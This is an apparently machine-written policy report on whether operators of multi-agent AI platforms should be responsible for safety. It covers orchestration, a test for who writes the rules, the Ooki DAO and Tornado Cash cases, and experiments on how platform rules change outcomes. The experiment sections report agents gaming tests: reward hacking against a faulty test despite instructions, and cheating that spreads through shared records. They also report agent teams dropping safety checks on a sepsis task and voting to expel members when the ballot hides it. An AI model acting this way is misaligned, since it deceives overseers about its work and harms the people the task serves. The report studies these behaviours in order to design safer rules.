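# Should the operators who write the rules of AI agent platforms be responsible for safety?

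## Agent platforms, their rules and the parties involved

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, such as booking a trip or repairing faulty software, with little human direction. An agent platform is any system in which several agents interact under common rules. On every platform, some party decides which agents may take part, what they may exchange, how work and money reach them and who can stop them. It is unsettled whether safety regulation and liability should apply to that party as well as to the company that trained the underlying AI model.

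### From model to agent

A model on its own takes an input, usually text, and produces an output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the two layers of software that turn a model into an agent. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as input. The scaffold gives the model tools and services, such as a web browser or a memory of earlier work. Two agents that use the same model can therefore differ greatly in the damage they could do, for example, if one can only read a calendar while the other can spend from a bank account.

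Once agents can affect what other agents do or know, interaction harm becomes possible, meaning harm that arises from how agents affect one another and need not involve a fault in any single agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that gives a team of agents a fixed daily allowance of credits for an outside software service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out long before the next day and every task stalls, including those of agents that used very little. No agent has malfunctioned. A quota for each agent would fix the problem, and the party in charge of the shared allowance is the one that can impose it.

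Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use road safety as an analogy in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Driver training changes the drivers, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the conditions under which drivers meet, and the two approaches often complement each other. On an agent platform, the interaction rules play the role of the traffic lights. They are the settings, protocols and terms that determine who may join, what agents may exchange, how tasks and money move, what is recorded and who can halt activity. The platform operator is the party that sets these rules and can change them while the platform is running.

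### Company workflow, marketplace and open network

Agent platforms differ most in how many parties own the agents. In a company workflow, one firm runs all of them. An insurer might have one agent that extracts details from claim documents, another that checks them against the policy, and an employee who approves large payments. The insurer chooses the agents, sets their permissions and can switch any of them off.

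A marketplace brings together agents whose owners want different things. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced one in June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work* (2026), builders list agents with a price for their services, and agents post tasks for other agents to complete. One listed agent takes a single request and a single payment, hires specialist agents from the marketplace, pays each from its own wallet and returns one report with receipts, according to its builder's account in HackQuest's *Foreman*. OKX controls the terms on which agents deal with each other, while each owner controls its own agent.

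An open network admits agents from anywhere. One example is Moltbook, a social site where AI agents post, vote and follow accounts. An agent's owner may not know who controls the other accounts, or whether a given account belongs to an agent at all. Reid and colleagues define open environments by the absence of any central authority, which fits the wider internet better than Moltbook, because Moltbook has an operator. The site's settings matter because, according to a disclosure that Reid and colleagues cite, they let anyone alter any existing post without proving their identity. Whoever writes the rules is also hardest to identify on open networks.

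In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast agent economy to emerge spontaneously, with few barriers between it and the human one. In mid-2026, the companies Reid and colleagues consulted often had several agents but still rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

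### How orchestration works

Orchestration means dividing a task, routing the parts to agents, passing information between them and combining the results. Microsoft offers five patterns for this in its Agent Framework, a software kit for building teams of agents. Agents can work in sequence or in parallel, hand control to each other, share a group conversation, or follow a manager agent. The manager pattern, which Microsoft calls Magentic, leaves the most decisions to the software.

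Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to compare the energy use of three AI models, estimate their carbon emissions and get a recommendation. A manager agent splits the task between a researcher agent, which is instructed not to do calculations, and a coder agent, which writes and runs programs. The manager first sends the researcher to find the numbers, then gives the coder the arithmetic. How well a split works depends on the information the manager has about the other agents. In *SAGE* (2026), a design for agents with many tools, the orchestrating model is given only the names of the available agents and their actions, so it may never assign a badly named agent the work that suits it.

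A person can review the plan before work begins. Microsoft's product asks for this approval by default in its .NET version but not in its Python version, and developers can change the setting in both. During the work, the manager updates a progress ledger in every round. The ledger records whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent goes next and what instruction that agent receives.

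The agents also need access to each other's findings. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a shared store with four compartments, for query analysis, previous steps, tool results and sub-goals. The orchestrator rebuilds the task's current state from this store at each step, so the agents don't have to pass around their full histories. In other designs, every agent publishes to a common pool and selects what it needs. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes this as often more flexible but more dependent on good filters, because a poor filter can let in noise and conflicting entries or miss something important.

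Agents that work in parallel may return contradictory answers. Microsoft's architecture guide advises against parallel work where no clear strategy exists for resolving such conflicts. Voting is one strategy, but agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots, as Reid and colleagues point out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

In SAGE, an evaluator then compares each result with its subtask, and another evaluator compares the combined results with the user's original request and decides whether to run another round. Some decisions go to a person instead. In a fraud-detection workflow that Microsoft describes, a high-risk assessment suspends the process until an analyst approves or rejects the recommendation. Work then resumes from a saved checkpoint.

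Teams of agents also get stuck, so the developer sets limits on when they start over and when they stop. In Microsoft's example, the developer allows ten rounds of work, three consecutive rounds without progress before the manager resets and makes a new plan, and two such resets. Microsoft writes, "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call."

### Ten kinds of interaction rule

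Most of these steps depend on a setting somebody chose. Marketplaces and open networks need further rules because strangers meet and make payments there. The table gives one setting for each kind of rule.

| Rule | What it fixes | A concrete setting | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Which agents may join | OKX reviews an agent before the agent goes live | HackQuest |
| Identity | How others recognise an agent | One shared agent identity applies across all payment types | The Block |
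| Messaging | What form messages take | A claims agent fills in fixed fields for policy number, date and amount | Reid and colleagues |
| Ranking and matching | Which agent gets which work | The orchestrator assigns subtasks using agent and action names | *SAGE* |
| Pricing | How agents pay each other | Standard services cost a fee per call; money for complex work goes through escrow | The Block |
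| Permissions | What an agent may do | Certain tools wait for a person's approval before they run | Microsoft |
| Shared memory | Which agent can read what | Each agent gets a view of the common history trimmed to its role | *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* |
| Records | What the platform keeps | An audit log captures every agent call and every model response | Microsoft |
| Disputes | How parties contest an outcome | The terms name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods | Reid and colleagues |
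| Halting | When activity must stop | The team gets at most ten rounds of work | Microsoft |

Even a mundane rule, such as requiring agents to use a form, can change an outcome. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without a departure airport or a cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the platform requires a form with fields for both details, the booking agent sees that they are blank and asks for the missing information.

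Some interaction rules are code and others are contract terms. Software can reject an incomplete form at once. A contract clause requiring fair dealing binds the agents' owners, but it is enforced only if someone notices a breach and pursues it.

### The parties

The model developer trains the underlying model. The agent builder turns that model into an agent by adding tools, memory and instructions. A deployer runs the agent in a professional capacity, while a user runs it as a private person. Besides the platform operator, there may be a protocol author, who publishes a common technical standard that agents use to exchange messages or payments. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, divide the market similarly, into model providers, agent providers, integration platforms and integration protocols. This report uses the full term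 "platform operator" because the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and others.

One company may hold several of these roles. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a feature in which a lead agent devises a search strategy and launches sub-agents to carry it out in parallel. Anthropic built this feature and trains the Claude models, so it is model developer, agent builder and platform operator at once, and the question of which of the three should be responsible for the product's safety hardly arises. The insurer with the claims workflow is deployer and platform operator, and perhaps agent builder too, but it probably bought access to another company's model.

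On the OKX marketplace, more companies share the roles. OKX operates the platform and also wrote a protocol. Its *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* presents an open standard for how agents quote prices, negotiate and pay. CertiK, a launch partner, offers a service that lets agents check the security of a crypto wallet before a transaction. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* reports that GenLayer, another launch partner, provides infrastructure for resolving disputes. So a platform operator may have an outside firm carry out part of a rule.

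How much a platform operator can see and control depends partly on whether it also supplies the agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish "bring-your-own" agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform supplies much as a bowling alley supplies shoes. A retailer that provides its own shopping agent is both agent builder and platform operator, and it can steer customers towards the products it prefers. When a shopper instead sends an agent that runs on an Anthropic model to Walmart's or Amazon's site, the retailer doesn't dictate the agent's programming and sees only what the agent shares of it. The retailer still decides whether the agent may enter and what it can do there.

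### Regulatory duty and liability

Responsibility for safety can take two legal forms. A regulatory duty applies before any harm occurs, and a public authority enforces it. Liability is an obligation to compensate for harm after it has happened, and the injured party enforces it through the courts. If a law required OKX to record every transaction between agents, a regulator could fine the company for missing records even if no customer had lost money. Under liability, a customer whose funds had disappeared in a chain of payments between agents would sue, and the court would have to decide whether OKX, the builder of one of the agents or somebody else should pay. In the United States, as Gabison and Xian explain, a claim over a harmful service usually depends on whether the provider took reasonable care, whereas product liability usually applies however careful the manufacturer was.

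Harm from interactions between agents complicates both forms of responsibility. A victim who wants compensation has to trace the loss to somebody, but Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes of multi-agent systems have no single point of failure. A regulator that wants to set duties in advance has to know which precautions work, but current tests rely on simplified simulations that differ widely from real use. Someone could consistently want platform operators to keep records and maintain an emergency stop, yet oppose making them pay for every loss on their platforms.

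Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, because interactions between agents create new risks there. This leaves open which party at that layer should be responsible, and whether the platform operator, as distinct from the model developer, should owe regulatory duties, bear liability, or both. The answer may differ between an insurer that owns every agent in its workflow, an exchange that hosts other people's agents, and a site that lets in agents from anywhere.

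## Who counts as the writer of the rules

Before a law can place duties on the platform operator, regulators and courts need a way to identify it. This is easy on the OKX marketplace, but harder when one group publishes the software, a company configures it, a user types the instructions and an agent divides up the work. Four powers help to identify the operator in such cases: setting and changing the interaction rules, excluding or halting agents, seeing activity across the platform, and profiting from it.

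### The four-power test

The platform operator is the person or organisation that can, at the time in question, both change an interaction rule of a running platform and enforce that rule by excluding agents or halting their actions. Visibility and profit strengthen the case for giving the operator duties or liability, but a party can be the operator without them.

The power to change the rules is necessary because a party that set a rule but can no longer revise it cannot respond if the rule turns out to be dangerous. The power to exclude or halt is necessary because a rule that nobody can enforce is only advice. A party with this power can usually change the rules too, since admission and halting are themselves interaction rules. The power to halt is not enough on its own. For example, a web host can take a marketplace offline but has no say in how agents trade there.

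Visibility into what agents do should not be a requirement, because a company could then escape responsibility by keeping no records. A party that controls the rules can usually require records. Visibility still matters because it affects what the party could have known. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents belong to several organisations, each organisation's logs stay with that organisation by default. The platform operator may therefore be the only party able to put together a full record. Profit is a poor guide to who controls the rules. An insurer earns no fees from dealings between its own agents but sets every rule they follow, while a builder who sells services on OKX earns money there but sets none of the marketplace's terms.

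A party counts as a writer of the rules if it is able to use a power over them, whether or not it has done so. Several parties can also hold a power jointly. For example, if a group of banks agrees on rules for their fraud-detection agents and no single bank can change a rule, the group as a whole is the platform operator. Because different parties often control different rules on the same platform, the test works best when applied to one rule at a time.

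### Protocols, frameworks and configured products

MCP (Model Context Protocol) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and A2A (Agent2Agent) is one for messages between agents from different makers. The people who write these protocols are not platform operators. They can publish a new version, but a running platform doesn't change until its operators adopt that version, and the protocol's writers can't disconnect a platform that ignores it. Adopters also have to settle many details themselves. For example, a message format can require a field called "deadline", but two organisations may still read the field differently. Reid and colleagues suggest that the platform's participation agreement should define such terms.

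The verdict changes if a protocol's author also runs a directory where agents look for tools. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that finds a product-comparison service in an open MCP directory. The service secretly harvests data, and no review board exists to remove it. If the directory's owner could delist the service but never checks, it has both necessary powers over that directory. Such directories may be hard to police because coding agents produce more and more of the tools. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in tools on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

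The maintainers of an open-source orchestration framework are in much the same position as protocol authors. Anyone can run a copy and change its settings, and the maintainers can neither halt that copy nor see what its agents do. Microsoft, for example, built a personal agent called Scout on technology from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and added security and administrative controls for organisations. Whoever holds those controls, rather than OpenClaw's maintainers, can set rules for the running agents.

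Maintainers choose the default settings, which many adopters will probably leave alone. This may be a good reason to expect careful design from them, but it doesn't make them platform operators as long as adopters can overrule the defaults. If the software installed updates that adopters couldn't refuse, the maintainers could change the rules of running platforms, and they would qualify. They may also qualify because they run the shared codebase, which is itself an agent platform. Contributors to OpenClaw use coding agents to write much of its code, and the maintainers decide which contributions to accept.

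A firm that configures a vendor's orchestration product is usually a platform operator, and the vendor may be one too. An insurer that builds its claims workflow in a hosted service has both necessary powers over its own agents. The vendor can typically suspend the insurer's account and may control settings that the insurer can't change, such as the barrier between different customers' agents. If the insurer lets agents make large payments without approval and they pay a fraudulent claim, the insurer wrote the rule that failed. If an update breaks the barrier between customers, the failed rule was one the vendor wrote. If the insurer instead runs the software on its own servers and the vendor has no access, the vendor has no more control over the agents than an open-source maintainer would.

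A firm may not know which settings its vendor controls. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen existing information gaps between the companies that supply models, those that supply systems and those that use them.

### Users and lead agents

A user who tells an assistant to have three agents research suppliers and a fourth check the results is dividing up the work for one task. That user is not the platform operator, because the service has already fixed how many agents the user may start, which tools the agents can use and when they must stop. Someone who can change those limits, for instance by running a framework on a home computer, is configuring a platform and counts as its operator for the same reason the insurer does. Whether the law should impose duties on hobbyists is a separate question.

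A lead agent that creates subagents isn't a legal person, so it can't owe a duty or pay compensation, even though it assigns the work, reads the results and can often stop a subagent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent designs and launches a group of subagents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the subagents or the lead agent, and on Mukherjee and Chang's analysis the user's request was too general to make the user directly liable.

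They would assign responsibility by examining the human choices behind the agent. A court would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safety features as a stand-in for care. It would then divide the blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. This list has no separate category for platform operators, although their settings determine whether an agent can create subagents. Reid and colleagues recommend that a new agent generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions, and the party that controls the orchestration software is the one that can enforce this. The writer of the rules is therefore whoever gives the lead agent its authority and can revoke it.

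Mukherjee and Chang cite Roman law as a precedent for holding the party that delegates authority liable. A master who gave a slave a fund to manage was liable for the slave's dealings up to the value of the fund, and fully liable for dealings he had ordered.

### Agents that vote on their own rules

Agents can also write lasting rules for each other. Rehm (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* with GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation in which five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. The fish left in the lake double each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs to catch seven units per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and if these can't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the simulation for good.

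After fishing, the agents discuss what to do and can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can change catch limits, fines, savings, the common treasury or the membership of the group. Before the vote, software runs each proposal on a copy of the simulation, and the ballot shows the effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again in every later round.

Rehm compared groups of agents that could make laws with groups that could only talk, using eight models from four companies and five runs per model in each condition. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without any agent starving. A group could expel members and still meet this standard.

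| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the plentiful lake is weak evidence that self-government helps. Taken alone, the comparison gave a p-value of 0.035, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time if laws had no effect. After Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons, the p-value was 0.211.

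In the lake that was too small, a group could survive only by drawing on reserves or by shrinking. Agents often proposed shrinking the group but rarely agreed to it. Across all three lakes, laws whose preview named an agent for expulsion made up 16.9% of proposals, and voters passed 1.6% of those laws. Starting the treasury with 100 units raised survival in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. When one agent could enact laws alone, survival there was 15.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

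Rehm then put versions of a single expulsion law to voters. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 54.7% when the expulsion would come in a later round and so didn't appear in the preview. Voters also approved the delayed expulsion more often when they read a one-sentence summary (74.3%) than when they read the full code (35.4%). Two-thirds of those who read the summary mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so most summary readers hadn't simply missed it.

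The agents wrote the laws, but Rehm decided what a law could change, which checks it had to pass, how voting worked and what the ballot showed. On a commercial platform, the operator would hold those powers. It could stop agents from voting on expulsion, and its choice of ballot could decide which laws pass. A five-agent fishery is a poor guide to how often real agents would expel each other, but the same conclusion about who writes the rules applies wherever agents vote inside software that somebody else controls.

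Rehm suggests that future versions could let agents write even these outer rules. Somebody would still be running the software and could switch it off, unless they had found a way to give up that ability.

### Markets with code that nobody can change

Blockchains are one way to do this. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, can run a market automatically. In the two most relevant US cases, which didn't involve AI agents, the courts had to consider who could change the code.

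One case concerned a market where people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company behind it, bZeroX, held administrator keys that let it update the code, suspend trading and direct funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) in which holders of a digital token vote on decisions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO and alleged that bZeroX's founders expected the transfer to put the market out of regulators' reach.

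In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that could be liable under the Commodity Exchange Act. He reasoned that the DAO controlled the market through its token holders, whose votes could update the code, suspend trading and direct funds. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned further violations and ordered the removal of the DAO's website.

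Ooki DAO had both necessary powers, and it also profited, since user fees went into its treasury. Visibility did not distinguish it from anyone else, because anyone can watch transactions on a public blockchain. The DAO did not check who its customers were, which Orrick counted as one of its three violations. Not knowing who they were was no defence, which supports leaving visibility out of the necessary powers.

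Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so Orrick took the CFTC's factual allegations as true. The CFTC (2023) called the decision precedent-setting, while legal experts in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* thought a default judgment had limited power to set a precedent. One lawyer told Blockworks that anyone who appeared for the DAO might have become personally liable as a member. The court still heard outside groups argue that the token holders' voting rights did not amount to operating the market, but Orrick disagreed because the token holders controlled the keys.

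Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't link a withdrawal to a deposit. At first its developers could update the pools' code, but in 2020 they permanently gave up this ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds, and six users sued.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for a federal appeals court that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law covers property, and the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them, alter them or exclude anyone from them. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine's owner can unplug it, while the people behind Tornado Cash could not stop the hackers. The Treasury also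 argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts, but Willett found that the fees came from a separate, changeable contract that registers middlemen, and that the pools paid nobody.

Under the four-power test, the pools have no platform operator today. Changeable contracts have one if somebody can both rewrite them and exclude users. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many DAOs keep some control over their networks and so probably fall outside the ruling.

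Willett did not decide whether the people who built Tornado Cash were liable for its use. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a jury convicted Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm has asked the judge for an acquittal. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial on the undecided charges is due to begin on April 26, 2027.

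If responsibility depends on control, developers have a reason to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that DAOs that keep their contracts upgradeable, as some legislation requires, may expose those contracts to sanctions again. Yet upgradeability also lets somebody repair a market. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to give up control by holding whoever makes the rules permanent responsible for that decision, even after they lose the power to reverse it, because they are still the platform operator when they make it.

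### When the model developer runs the platform

The distinction between roles helps determine what a company should do even when it holds every role, as Anthropic does with its research feature. A company fulfilling a duty to test the underlying model, for example, might never discover that subagents sharing an allowance need quotas. Similarly, Hacker and Holweg want regulators to treat agents as AI systems with distinct obligations, even though agents generally run on general-purpose models.

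The distinction matters more when the platform is open to other companies' agents. A model developer might run a marketplace where two agents built on a rival's model bid against each other until their owners lose large sums. Duties on model developers would not cover the marketplace's owner, because it trained neither agent, but as platform operator it could have capped the bids. The marketplace owner's own agents may trade there too. Reid and colleagues treat a platform's own agents as just another participant, which is reasonable for studying how agents affect one another. For assigning responsibility, however, it matters that this participant's owner can rewrite the rules for all the others.

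## Evidence that interaction rules cause or prevent harm

Making platform operators responsible for safety would achieve little if their rules didn't affect it. The best way to test whether they do is to run the same model on the same task under two different rules and compare the results. An experiment that only shows agents causing harm is weaker evidence, because a different rule might not have prevented it. Rehm's fishery experiment did compare rules this way, but its one promising result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Several other experiments from 2026 found much larger effects.

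### Teams with a shared task

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on two programming tasks. They used five Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model. They assigned the rules at random and ran most combinations of model and rules about 30 times.

In the first task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how agents traded lives against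 money, with the single agent's choice as the standard.

In the basic team, a manager agent split the programming into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. The coders could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

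In the second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set that was half misinformation. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so safety again conflicted with the business goal. The teams did worse than single agents by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the teams' rules. The table shows how each change affected safety compared with the basic team, averaged across the five models. The last row shows the effect of replacing the team with a single agent.

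| Change | Sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Recommendations free of misinformation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All agents share a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| The manager writes a safety document before dividing the work | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any file | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document and safety lead together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
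| One agent does all the work | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Combining the document with the safety lead worked best. On the sepsis task, it was the only change that reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level, but on the news task, it left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points below the single agent.

Some equally sensible-sounding precautions did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues required a second agent to approve each coder's work, and tried dedicated reviewers, fellow coders and the manager in that role. This did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, making every coder personally responsible for safety did not work either. A platform operator could easily be wrong to assume that adding a review step had solved the problem.

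Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else, probably explains the result on the sepsis task. Another model checked the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. Because the experiment randomly assigned only the rules, it is stronger evidence that the rules had an effect than that diffusion of responsibility was the reason.

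A smaller test covered ten consulting assignments, some ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. Another model graded the proposals and rated those from teams running on Opus 4.1 as less ethical than those from a single agent. Most of the other models tested had a smaller gap between teams and single agents. Adding an independent ethics lead to the Opus 4.1 teams raised their scores above the single agent's.

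The safer versions cost more in these experiments because a program that catches more sepsis cases generally treats more patients. A company that judged its team of agents on cost alone might prefer the basic version.

### The shared record

Many platforms let agents see what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

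Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

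Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 team members cheated.

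When the record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid then made small changes to what agents saw alongside a cheat. The table shows the share of GPT-5.6-luna agents that cheated with and without each change. Before the change, the cheat was labeled "accepted" in every row except the last, where it had no label.

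| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest agent leaves a note in the record | 96% | 93% |
| The record drops its "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Nothing explains how code gets accepted | 96% | 81% |
| A note above the cheat admits that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| A line says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent posts a warning in the team chat | 64% | 21% |

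Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. A rejected entry still shows other agents code that passes the faulty test, which no correct solution can pass. Hiding rejected entries might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

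The timing of warnings also mattered. After a chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents' warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Whoever runs the record decides whether to do either.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

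These experiments isolate the effect of a rule unusually well, because often only one line of text changed. They are weaker evidence of how often cheating would start on a real platform, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

### Agents with different owners

On a marketplace or a shared calendar, agents work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared having one coordinating agent act for everyone in such a group with giving each person a separate agent. In 77 scenarios with up to five models, the separate agents generally produced worse results for the group.

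In one set of scenarios, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead agent, which had no jobs of its own and directed the others, improved the Claude teams' results at every group size.

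The clearest test of a platform rule involved group food orders, restaurant reservations and trips. In each scenario, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the test checked whether the final order respected it. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases, and in the rest it ordered before reading its messages.

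Paliskara and colleagues repeated the runs in which Claude teams had failed, using different rules. A software check that blocked checkout while an agent had unread messages made a large difference, but giving one lead agent sole control of checkout made almost none.

| Rule for the repeated run | Request respected, Opus 5 | Request respected, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
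| Only a lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Checkout stays blocked until the agent reads its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Many failed runs succeeded on a second try with no change (first row), so the comparison needed a control. In a separate test, written house rules against checking out early and overriding other people's choices also helped, but the Claude teams remained well behind the coordinator. Agents could ignore the written rules but could not bypass the software check.

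Written instructions did work in a clinic where agents competed for urgent appointments. The most effective set told agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. It raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Contrary to the earlier result on messaging, Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. So a rule that helps on one platform can do harm on another, and operators have to test each rule on the platform where it will apply.

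A platform can cause problems even when it sends every agent the same accurate information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services or waited. A group could complete the maximum of eight jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. Agents on the same model tended to react alike, and giving each agent a different random number spread their choices better than giving them all the same one. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar problem with a shared traffic warning, where the agents reacted the same way and the group's results stayed poor.

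### Offers and search results in a marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents bought from agents representing restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a slow business with a better or cheaper product would usually lose.

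This finding shows a harm, but not that a rule could prevent it. Bansal and colleagues tested only a market that let agents pay as soon as an offer arrived. A platform operator could, for example, hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together in random order. That would remove the reward for speed, though an agent might still favour the offer it read first.

Bansal and colleagues varied the market's search function while keeping the models the same. When the search returned the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The number of results is a simple setting that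 the platform operator controls, but its effect depended heavily on the model.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may compare offers more carefully, so the exact figures will probably be out of date soon.

### Ranking rules and collusion

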